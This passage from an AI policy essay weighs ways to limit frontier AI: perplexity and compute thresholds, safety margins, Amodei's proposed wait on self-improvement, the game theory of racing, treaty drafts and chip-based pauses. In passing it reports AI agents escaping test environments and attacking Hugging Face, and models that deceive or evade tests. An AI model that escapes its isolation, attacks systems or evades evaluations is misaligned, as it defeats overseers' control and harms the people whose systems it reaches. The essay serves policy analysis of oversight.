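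Companies would also have to agree on which text to test models on. Pachocki reported results on OpenAI's internal code because the company relies on those numbers most, but he acknowledges that code was a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A developer that wanted to avoid a cap measured on code could train its model on less code. The model would score worse while it kept improving at chemistry or persuasion. An independent body could make this harder by testing every model on several kinds of text that it keeps secret.

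Mowshowitz would start more modestly, by having each company publish how its scores change from one of its models to the next. Anthropic had not published any such figures when he wrote. He says the company prefers capability tests but has not named a concrete alternative. He acknowledges that securities law may prevent it from releasing the figures until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market flotation ends.

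### Leaving a safety margin

A limit should take effect before the danger does, so regulators need to know how far a model could go past its last measurement before anyone stopped it. That depends partly on how fast models are improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity scores. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one.

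OpenAI published scores for only 13 models, so a few of them could substantially change the recent rate. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text.

Suppose regulators believe abilities beyond today's monitoring will appear at a score of 0.70. Lower scores mean more capable models, so the limit needs to be above 0.70 to leave a margin. If a measurement can be wrong by 0.01, the limit should be at least 0.71. If companies report scores only every three months, the best model's score could fall by another 0.039 between reports at the recent rate of improvement, which raises the limit to about 0.75, or about 0.72 at the earlier rate.

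Adding another 0.02 for reasoning and other gains that the score misses gives 0.77. OpenAI already has a model beyond that, so the limit would immediately stop training at that level. That might be right, but its supporters would have to defend it as an immediate stop, not as a precaution for later.

More frequent measurement would let regulators set a less restrictive limit. If companies checked the score throughout every training run and training stopped automatically at the limit, most of the 0.039 margin would be unnecessary. Inspectors would cost far less than keeping a useful model from the public for several months.

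Capability tests need a margin too, and its size depends on how many times testers run each test. Suppose a model crosses the limit if it escapes from a properly isolated environment in at least one run in 1,000. If testers see no escapes in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of not escaping in 300 runs. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without an escape to be equally confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. This also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

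Testers can get earlier warning by watching for the steps that lead to an escape. OpenAI's agents caused an outage in its shared software several days before the main attack on Hugging Face. A rule requiring a halt and a full review at the first such sign would have left more room for error than one triggered only when an agent reached an outside server.

### Using the three measures together

The three measures become available at different times, so it makes sense to combine them. A regulator could use planned compute to decide which developers have to report. During training, an unexpectedly good log-perplexity could trigger a pause until testers have examined the model. The test results would determine whether the developer may continue. A company would find it harder to cheat on all three measures, since attention would be drawn to a model that reached a surprisingly low log-perplexity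 with very little compute, or one that had an excellent log-perplexity but failed easy tests.

Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" allows for such an arrangement. It would be more complicated than using a single number, and regulators would need staff who could judge conflicting results. For example, if log-perplexity passed the alarm level but the tests found nothing, the staff would have to decide how long to keep testing.

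### Numbers chosen because they are easy to measure

People are often tempted to choose a number because it is already available. The 2023 letter set its pause at GPT-4, then the newest model, without showing that danger began just above it. The thresholds of 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP are round numbers, and a developer can work out from its chips and training schedule whether a model will exceed them. That convenience is reason enough to use them for deciding who must file a report, but it is a poor reason to forbid a model.

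A sensible way to check a proposed number is to ask its supporters about two models. One stays within the limit but helps its agents break out of a well-isolated test. The other exceeds the limit but is easy to monitor and proves harmless in thorough testing. If the supporters would allow the first and ban the second, they are defending the number even where it fails to track harm. If they would change the rule, they should write into it who can change it and on what evidence.

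A limit is in the right place when its supporters can explain why models beyond it are likely to cause the harm they named, and when it leaves enough margin for measurement errors, abilities the measure misses, and progress between tests.

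## Decide whether to limit speed instead of level

The faster AI improves, the bigger the margin a fixed limit needs. Some people prefer a pace limit, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes as moderating when AI above a given level arrives.

A speed limit can be quite permissive. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed the AI employees' letter in July 2026 and wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". He worries about how much AI will speed up if nobody intervenes.

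### Safeguards that take calendar time

Testing models, repairing software and passing laws take weeks or months however clever AI becomes. This work may keep up if new models arrive once a year, but it probably won't if they arrive once a month.

Models could start arriving that quickly if each one helps to build the next. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. A two-month safety review would fit within the three months of the third generation but not the six weeks of the fourth. The sixth generation would take about 11 days.

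Progress may not speed up like that. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows for cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* suggests that software progress could become about ten times faster once AI can do all AI research, but lists several things that could slow it: good ideas become harder to find, experiments need a lot of computing power, and developers have to retrain each new model from scratch. The evidence so far shows a much smaller increase. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had said before then that it had seen no sustained doubling in its research.

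### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei argued for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than the ones in that attack, could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this.

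Amodei thinks the campaigners who asked for a pause in 2023 were too early, because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive anyone much, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology with "experiments on bacteria". Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

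NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* lists what he wants companies to do with the time: fix weaknesses in monitoring and isolation, improve alignment, learn more about what happens inside models, and design tests that are harder for models to evade. His proposal has an advantage over a bare request for delay because outsiders can check whether the work is happening.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause for three reasons. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

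The worry about authoritarian states is a reason only against stopping unilaterally, and thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause those states joined. The benefits lost by waiting are a reason against any delay, including a small one like the one he proposes. His belief that companies can build AI safely matters most, because if they can't, neither of the other reasons makes building it wise. Thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how Anthropic would find out that the belief was wrong.

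### Five principles for a law

Amodei would apply his law only to companies at the frontier. Diario TI sets out its five parts:

- Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and they report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models for dangers such as biological misuse and loss of control, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
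- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks.
- A much more capable model has to wait before it can help build its successors.
- Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The wait is the only one of them that truly limits speed. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. Safety work would be exempt, so researchers could use the new model straight away to look for its own flaws or to improve monitoring. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he doesn't object to the ordinary help AI already gives, such as writing code to filter training data.

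The fifth principle sets a conditional threshold that slows a company only if its safeguards are late. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, and that he would let an agency set the thresholds. The preference fits his view that the danger depends on how people build AI. A compute cap would treat careful and careless developers alike, while a threshold lets a careful developer go ahead as soon as its safeguards are ready. But a compute cap is easier to check, and Amodei's proposal, like OpenAI's, still lacks numbers.

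### What Anthropic has done itself

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own new frontier models, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. Safety work can begin once the company approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen it.

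The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay, and he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in internal systems. Business Today reports that Anthropic is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, while smaller research projects continue.

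A third measure affects customers. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Like any limit on release, the pause does not restrict research inside the company.

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But it also notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in its share prospectus of 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the delay is more likely to be real.

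### The arithmetic of waiting

How much a wait slows AI progress depends on how far apart the generations are. If they are normally 90 days apart, for example, and the wait is added to each gap, a 14-day wait means a new generation every 104 days, which slows progress by about 13%. A 60-day wait slows it by 40%, and a 90-day wait by half.

Those figures hold only if all research on capability stops during the wait, but the company's staff and older models would keep working. If the older models do this research half as fast as the new one, they complete 30 days' worth of its work during a 60-day wait. The next generation arrives after 120 days instead of 150.

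| Wait | Slowdown if research stops | If the older model is half as fast | If the older model is 80% as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | 7% | 3% |
| 60 days | 40% | 25% | 12% |
| 90 days | 50% | 33% | 17% |

The effect could be even smaller if the company scheduled the wait during work that doesn't need the new model, such as a long pretraining run already under way on other chips.

The table also shows that a wait is most useful when the new model is much better than the old one, because the old model can't replace it and the wait has nearly its full effect. When the new model is barely better, the wait hardly slows anything, but putting the new model to work also carries little risk.

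A wait also slows progress more as AI speeds up. With generations 180 days apart, a 60-day wait slows progress by at most 25%. With generations 30 days apart, it could slow progress by two-thirds. However fast AI became, a new model could help build a better one at most about six times a year with a 60-day wait, or 26 times with a 14-day wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. The comparison fits if the wait is long enough to break the chain, though older models could still produce new ones during the wait at their own speed.

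Unlike the 14-day wait, Anthropic's training delay happens only once. It moves every later model back by six weeks but leaves the time between them unchanged. Three rounds of the wait would add up to the same six weeks, and a fourth would exceed it.

### Is the wait long enough?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is absurdly short. He assumes that AI would be beyond human control after six more generations of self-improvement, so waiting 14 days each time would gain only 84 days. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects even to the longer legal wait. According to Common Dreams, he told TechCrunch that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

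Amodei replies that 14 days is a first step, and that even a short wait stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. That is true, but his aim is to gain a year or two. At 90 days a generation, a 14-day wait would take 26 generations, or more than seven years, to gain one year. A 90-day wait would take four generations, or about two years. If older models kept working during the waits at half the new model's speed, both would take twice as many generations. The legal proposal could therefore achieve Amodei's aim if AI is still several generations from the critical level, but Anthropic's own rule almost certainly could not.

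Häggström makes a deeper objection by comparing AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says they need to stop the car, because driving more slowly doesn't remove the cliff. But slowing down does help if the driver can then see the edge in time to brake. Likewise, a pace limit is useful if people can recognise a dangerous model during the time they gain and have the power to stop, which is why Amodei pairs the wait with thresholds that regulators could enforce.

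Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone could recognise the danger, because scientists don't know how to judge reliably what a model might do. They argue that case-by-case approval could therefore let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This problem is serious for the threshold but less so for the wait, which applies whether or not testers have found anything wrong.

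### Ways around the wait

Amodei's wait covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could evade the rule by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, none of which triggers it. The exemption for safety work leaves another gap. A researcher might use the new model to make AI follow instructions more reliably and call this alignment, although the same work would make the next model better at research.

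Tech Trenches also complains that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety, and that the essay mentions no public record of how the company uses the model during the 14 days. Evaluators inside the company could reduce this problem by examining logs of every job the new model does. But Thezvi warns that AI companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. According to Diario TI, METR's report on Anthropic appeared with much of the evidence removed for commercial reasons.

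A law could close some of these gaps. It could measure each model against the last one that completed a waiting period, so that small improvements add up. It could also require a company to list in advance the safety projects that will use the model, and let evaluators see everything those projects produce. A determined company might still cheat, but it would have to mislead people who were looking at its records.

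### Who bears the burden

A company that waits alone may fall behind without doing much to slow the frontier. Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's plan, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If two companies were level and only one waited 60 days in every generation, it would be about six months behind after three generations, and the other would determine how fast the frontier advanced. Amodei calls even six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

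He concludes that the rule must bind everyone. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. Häggström instead thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its rivals do. He is right that waiting would reduce the danger from Anthropic's own models, but the effect on the total danger depends on how rivals respond, which a company can't know in advance.

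A universal rule could still be hard on smaller companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made critics' favourite argument when he said established companies would write the rules and "close the club behind them". The proposed law exempts companies far from the frontier, but one trying to reach it would have to pay for testing and evaluators out of a much smaller budget. The wait itself need not hurt smaller companies. If it applied only to models well ahead of the best in the industry, a company catching up could keep working while the leaders waited. Amodei's wording doesn't make clear whether "greater" means greater than a company's own last model or greater than everyone's.

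There is also some reason to doubt that Anthropic will fight for the rule. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the only federal bill the company has backed was a much weaker draft, which surfaced in October. This is not evidence about whether a wait would work. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it, which would be a fair test of the company's intentions.

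### Treating delay as safety

A wait protects people only if developers use the time well, which is easy to forget when the wait is set at a round number of days. Sixty days is long enough for some security reviews but far too short for a new monitoring method that takes a year to develop, so supporters should base the length of the wait on the slowest safeguard.

A pace limit also can't replace a cap if the harm comes from the level itself. For someone who thinks people could never control superintelligence, delaying it from 2030 to 2032 gains only two more years of life. Slowing down makes sense to someone who thinks people could control it with enough preparation, but that person has little reason to forbid it forever.

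Limiting speed instead of level is prudent when its supporters can name safeguards that would be ready with more time, show that the limit provides that time despite older models and workarounds, and give someone the power to stop development if the safeguards are still not ready.

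## Check that the limit would hold and not backfire

A limit with a sensible level and speed can still fail if somebody ignores it or if it makes AI more dangerous. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) takes both problems seriously but still wants governments and companies to be able to stop AI development. He works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would hold AI back for several years on the way to superintelligence, and his doubts are mostly about what would happen in the actual world.

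### The race between two developers

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be less hopeless than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In Carlsmith's example, a country believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and perhaps 10% if both go slowly and use the time for safety work.

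Suppose each developer scores extinction at 0, a world shaped by its rival at 40, a world the two shape together at 70, and a world it shapes alone at 100. If both race, each thinks it has an even chance of finishing first. Each cell in the table gives A's average score, then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 63, 63 | 16, 50 |
| A races | 50, 16 | 33, 33 |

If B holds back, A should hold back too, because winning isn't worth an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk. If B races, A does better by racing. Both sides holding back and both sides racing are therefore stable outcomes once each side expects the other to stick to its choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Carlsmith warns that a country can cause its rival to cheat by assuming that it will.

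The scores in the table change if one side doesn't believe in the danger. A developer that puts the risk at zero expects a score of 100 from racing alone and 70 from holding back together, so it will race whatever its rival does. It also expects 70 if both race, so it would gain nothing from an agreement to hold back. Negotiators would have to convince it that the danger is real before they could bargain with it.

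### When holding back alone helps

If B will race anyway, the effect of A's restraint depends on what B's success would mean. The same risks of 50% and 60% lead to three different answers.

| Situation | Risk if A races too | Risk if A holds back | Effect of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first system matters, and either developer could be first | 55% | 60% | Worse |
| Only the first system matters, and A would not have been first | 60% | 60% | None |
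| Both developers finish, and each system could independently cause extinction | 80% | 60% | Better |

The 80% is what remains after multiplying the chances that each system is safe (50% × 40% = 20%). In that case A should stop even if B never does. Olle Häggström's view that a company should delay regardless of what its rivals do fits this row best. Nobody knows whether the first superintelligence would prevent a second, so a developer that justifies racing by saying "someone worse will do it" is assuming that it would, as in the top row.

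A developer that is ahead can slow down without falling behind, but only until its lead runs out. Carlsmith calls this burning a lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause on anyone else, they might gain a couple of years.

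A race between companies in the same country is easier to restrain, because their government can bind all of them. At present, they can use one another as an excuse for loosening their own limits. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Carlsmith is still fairly pessimistic about national regulation, but more hopeful about it than about international agreements, since states exist partly to solve this kind of problem. The international race is harder to restrain because no government has authority over both the United States and China.

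### Less careful developers take the lead

If a strict limit binds only some developers, the others can attract their customers, investors and researchers. The most capable systems then come from whoever has the weakest safeguards. A democracy that limits itself could also give an authoritarian rival a lasting military and economic advantage. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

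The six-month estimate suggests that a strict American cap would soon stop protecting anyone if China ignored it. But no country has tried such a cap, so the argument rests on reasoning about incentives and guesses about how far behind rivals are. Supporters sometimes answer that a national pause is a stopgap until the world agrees on a global one. *AI pause will likely backfire* calls a global pause highly unlikely and argues that describing a national pause as a stopgap doesn't make the global one happen. Supporters should therefore say whether the national pause would still be worth having if no other country followed.

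Supporters of a limit have two decent replies. First, a country can keep its pause shorter than its lead, or make the stricter part of its law take effect only when rivals accept the same terms. Second, racing is also dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that if rival states see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may be more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States. Patell and Guest want the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A country could show this restraint in using AI without capping its capability, but their argument does mean that winning the race might not make the winner safe.

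### An overhang builds up

An overhang is a stock of unused hardware or ideas that builds up during a pause and allows a jump in AI capability when the pause ends. If the world's supply of AI chips doubled every year during a two-year pause, the first big training run afterwards could use four times as much computing power. People would then have to adapt to several years' worth of new abilities at once. The AI Futures Project warns that this could happen when an international agreement ends, and Nick Bostrom counts it among the ways a pause could backfire.

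The evidence is theoretical and mixed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab whose computing power keeps growing while it pauses. The lab faces some danger for every month it holds an AI model and some for every step to a better one. After an early pause, it catches up quickly, so it spends less time holding the more dangerous models that come later. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated danger while the lab waits and removes 0.201 afterwards. A later pause is worse because the lab holds a more capable model while it waits. If the pause starts after about month 13, it does more harm than good.

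In this model the overhang makes an early pause safer, contrary to the usual fear. The result depends on assuming that a step taken twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If the danger rises faster, catching up could add risk, and nobody has measured whether it does. Bostrom recommends pausing late because he expects researchers to learn most from a finished system, so the two models also differ on when to pause.

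The best way to prevent a hardware overhang is to limit the production of chips as well as their use. Governments could also end a pause in steps, with a small increase in permitted computing power and a round of testing each time. Neither method stops researchers from having ideas during the pause.

### Safety researchers lose access to strong models

A cap also keeps researchers from studying the models it forbids. For example, OpenAI could not have learned from testing GPT-4 how hard Astra is to monitor.

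Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops development, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. He wants a limit to provide for both and to leave room for safety research in the meantime, including research done by AI systems. That would require allowing researchers some capable models and a good deal of computing power. He also objects to picturing one long pause after which everyone goes back to racing, and would instead apply the standards again at each new level of capability.

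Some campaigners would rather ban nearly everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't think today's researchers are clever enough to solve alignment, and want to spend the pause enhancing human intelligence so that cleverer people can try. Carlsmith expects enhancement to take more than a decade if it depends on changing biological brains, and doubts a pause would last that long.

A limit that lets inspectors approve individual models is hard to arrange between rival countries. To approve an American model, an international inspector would need to see how it works. An inspector secretly working for China could pass the methods to a hidden Chinese project, which would shorten the time the pause could safely last. An inspector secretly working for the US could do the same with Chinese methods. A ban with no approval process avoids this problem.

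For the first few years, though, the loss to safety research may be small. Researchers still can't explain or prevent much of what existing models do, so they would have plenty to work on. The objection becomes more serious the longer a cap lasts and the lower it is.

### Enforcement concentrates power

Carlsmith's biggest worry is that a limit on AI could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve or block AI models without owning one, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without building them. No neutral regulator has that authority over countries, so states might merge their AI work into one project or let one country enforce the rules through military superiority. In either case, whoever decided which AI was too dangerous could also control the most powerful AI in existence.

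Enforcing limits on research would be even more intrusive. A data centre is large and uses a lot of electricity, but a better training method can start as an idea in someone's head. To be confident that nobody was working on one, governments would have to watch many researchers closely. Carlsmith finds that level of surveillance much scarier than anything needed to track chips.

An agreement also needs a way to respond if a member throws out the inspectors. The last resort would be a cyberattack or a military strike on the offender's data centres. Carlsmith mentions that members could deliberately build approved data centres in places that others could attack. That might deter cheating, but it would also make a war between great powers easier to start.

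Enforcing a limit on AI could concentrate power, but so could unlimited development, if one company or government gets far ahead. Carefully written rules could reduce the danger from enforcement by dividing oversight among several independent bodies and making their powers expire. The risk of concentrated power is therefore a much stronger objection to some limits than to others, and anyone campaigning for a limit should say who would enforce it and what would stop them abusing that power.

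### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they say could take decades. The United States and China would lead it and be the first members of its executive council. Other countries could join in return for security and access to permitted AI, or face sanctions if they refused.

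The agreement has two compute thresholds:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
- Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs approval and monitoring.

Smaller training runs need no permission. The upper threshold is a thousandth of the cap Anthony Aguirre proposes and lower than the amount of compute used to train several existing models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. People could keep using models like it, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low.

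To enforce the thresholds, intelligence agencies and police would first locate existing AI chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each averaged 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, together they would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

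At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of the checking, which would allow more uses of the chips with fewer visits. Scher and colleagues also want countries to reach the full agreement in stages.

The agreement would also ban some AI research, because better methods could make a small training run more dangerous. The drafters cite limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents. Carlsmith gives a less encouraging precedent, the convention on biological weapons, which had no effective means of verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years despite the convention.

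Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and creating some openings for authoritarian rule. They believe it would work technically if countries adopted it today, but admit that the political will does not exist.

### The ten-year pause built into chips

The researchers who proposed inference-only chips in October 2026 would enforce a pause mainly through chip factories. Once the new chips were available in quantity, governments would phase out the old ones that could train models. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by three of the researchers in Mint, explains the plan. One version of the chip would have a single approved model built permanently into its circuits. Such chips already exist, but few companies want one while better models keep arriving,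 so a pause would make them a better investment.

Governments could enforce this because so few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, and it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for their mirrors. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *AI breakout time* adds that officials can trace a $400 million purchase much more easily than a $40,000 one. William Fithian told Nautilus that China has come closest to making everything itself, but still needs parts from abroad.

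Fithian also argues that cheating on a useful scale would be hard to hide. Training a model well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the owner would have to pretend the whole time that the chips were doing something else. He says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone.

The plan has gaps, several of which the paper acknowledges. Governments would need a thorough count of existing chips, and companies that own the approved models could become monopolies. The plan would allow internationally run research sites with training chips, which partly answers the worry about safety research. The ten-year version assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can check on the other, which is the hardest condition to meet.

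| | Draft agreement | Chip-based pause |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Governments can find most existing chips and track new ones | A few suppliers stay irreplaceable, and factories can make useful chips that can't practically train models |
| Hidden facilities | Agencies and inspectors can find any sizeable group of unmonitored chips | Training beyond the frontier takes too many chips for too long to hide |
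| Algorithmic progress | Research bans slow it, and members can change the thresholds | It is slow enough for a pause to last about ten years |

### How better methods wear a limit down

The weakest assumption in both plans is about algorithmic progress. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a cheater with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match the paused leader in a little over two years. The last column below shows when someone could train a model like Astra without exceeding the draft agreement's upper threshold, assuming Astra took 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

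| Compute needed halves every | Cheater with 10% of the compute catches up | Cheater with 1% catches up | An Astra takes only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 4.3 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 6.9 years |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years | 12.1 years |

If the compute needed to train an Astra halved every 8 months, it would fall about 33,000-fold in ten years. Training one would then take three or four chips for five months instead of 100,000. For it to still take 10,000 chips after ten years, the compute needed would have to halve only about once every three years.

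The search for better methods might well slow down, because it relies partly on large experiments that a pause would prevent, and no trend is certain to continue for a decade. But AI systems could speed up the search. The chip proposal acknowledges that the length of the pause depends on this. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-threatening AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, but doubts it could do so for decades. Those few years are still valuable, because he expects safety research to make its easiest gains first.

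Waiting to build such a system is also risky. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists the spread of hardware and continued algorithmic progress among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. That is a good reason to start counting chips now, before anyone has decided whether to impose a cap.

### Can inspectors tell running from training?

Until inference-only chips replace the old ones, inspectors have to check that ordinary chips are only running models, not training them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three methods, at least one of which would have to work very well. Inspectors could require proof that over 95% of the chips' computation or memory is busy with declared work. They could wipe the memory every few minutes, so that a hidden training run kept losing its progress. Or they could recompute the model's answers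 on trusted machines and compare the results, so that less than 0.01% of the output could carry hidden messages. As far as its author knows, nobody has demonstrated any of these methods to the required standard.

Even perfect checks would cover only the chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes this point about secret data centres, where people could invent new methods and use them. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so a small hidden site could have an existing AI do forbidden research. To rule that out, inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant group of chips in the world. Detecting one enormous training run is much easier, so a limit that requires only that is more likely to hold.

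### What governments have said

Neither the United States nor China wanted a joint slowdown in early December 2026. Amodei and other company heads had called for one in September, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). Some Chinese academics had already questioned Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares days before calling for a slowdown in June.

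Senior Chinese AI figures rejected the companies' November proposals as well. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, as saying that "development is paramount". But Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is close to the self-improving AI Amodei worries about. Another speaker, Gong Ke, wanted to require companies to report incidents. An agreement on either point looks easier to reach than one on a general cap.

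The US–China dialogue announced in September aims for less than a slowdown. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent said it was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Free Press Journal says the status of the dialogue and the incident channel is unclear, and that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen.

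These talks could still matter in a stag hunt, where each side needs some reason to expect restraint from the other. A shared definition of an AI incident and a working hotline would be a start. In the Associated Press's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release is harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement is harder still. The two governments have not publicly signed any of these agreements.

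Britain wants to bring in more countries. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that he would seek a "Manchester compact" on AI at the G20 summit he hosts in November 2027. He cited a letter from AISI, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four safeguards, none of which caps capability or slows it down: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit.

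The compact would need American and Chinese approval to have much effect. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI needs careful watching, but VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Burnham is expected to start with private talks and make no major move when he takes over the G20 presidency in Miami in December, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which retells a Politico report from early that month. One official described the plan as almost a "coalition of the willing". Such a group could agree on tests and share inspectors, but it could not stop the United States or China. China also objects to closed blocs in AI, according to UA.News' *China urges against blocs in AI development*, so a club of American allies might make China less likely to agree.

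### Asking whether a limit is perfect

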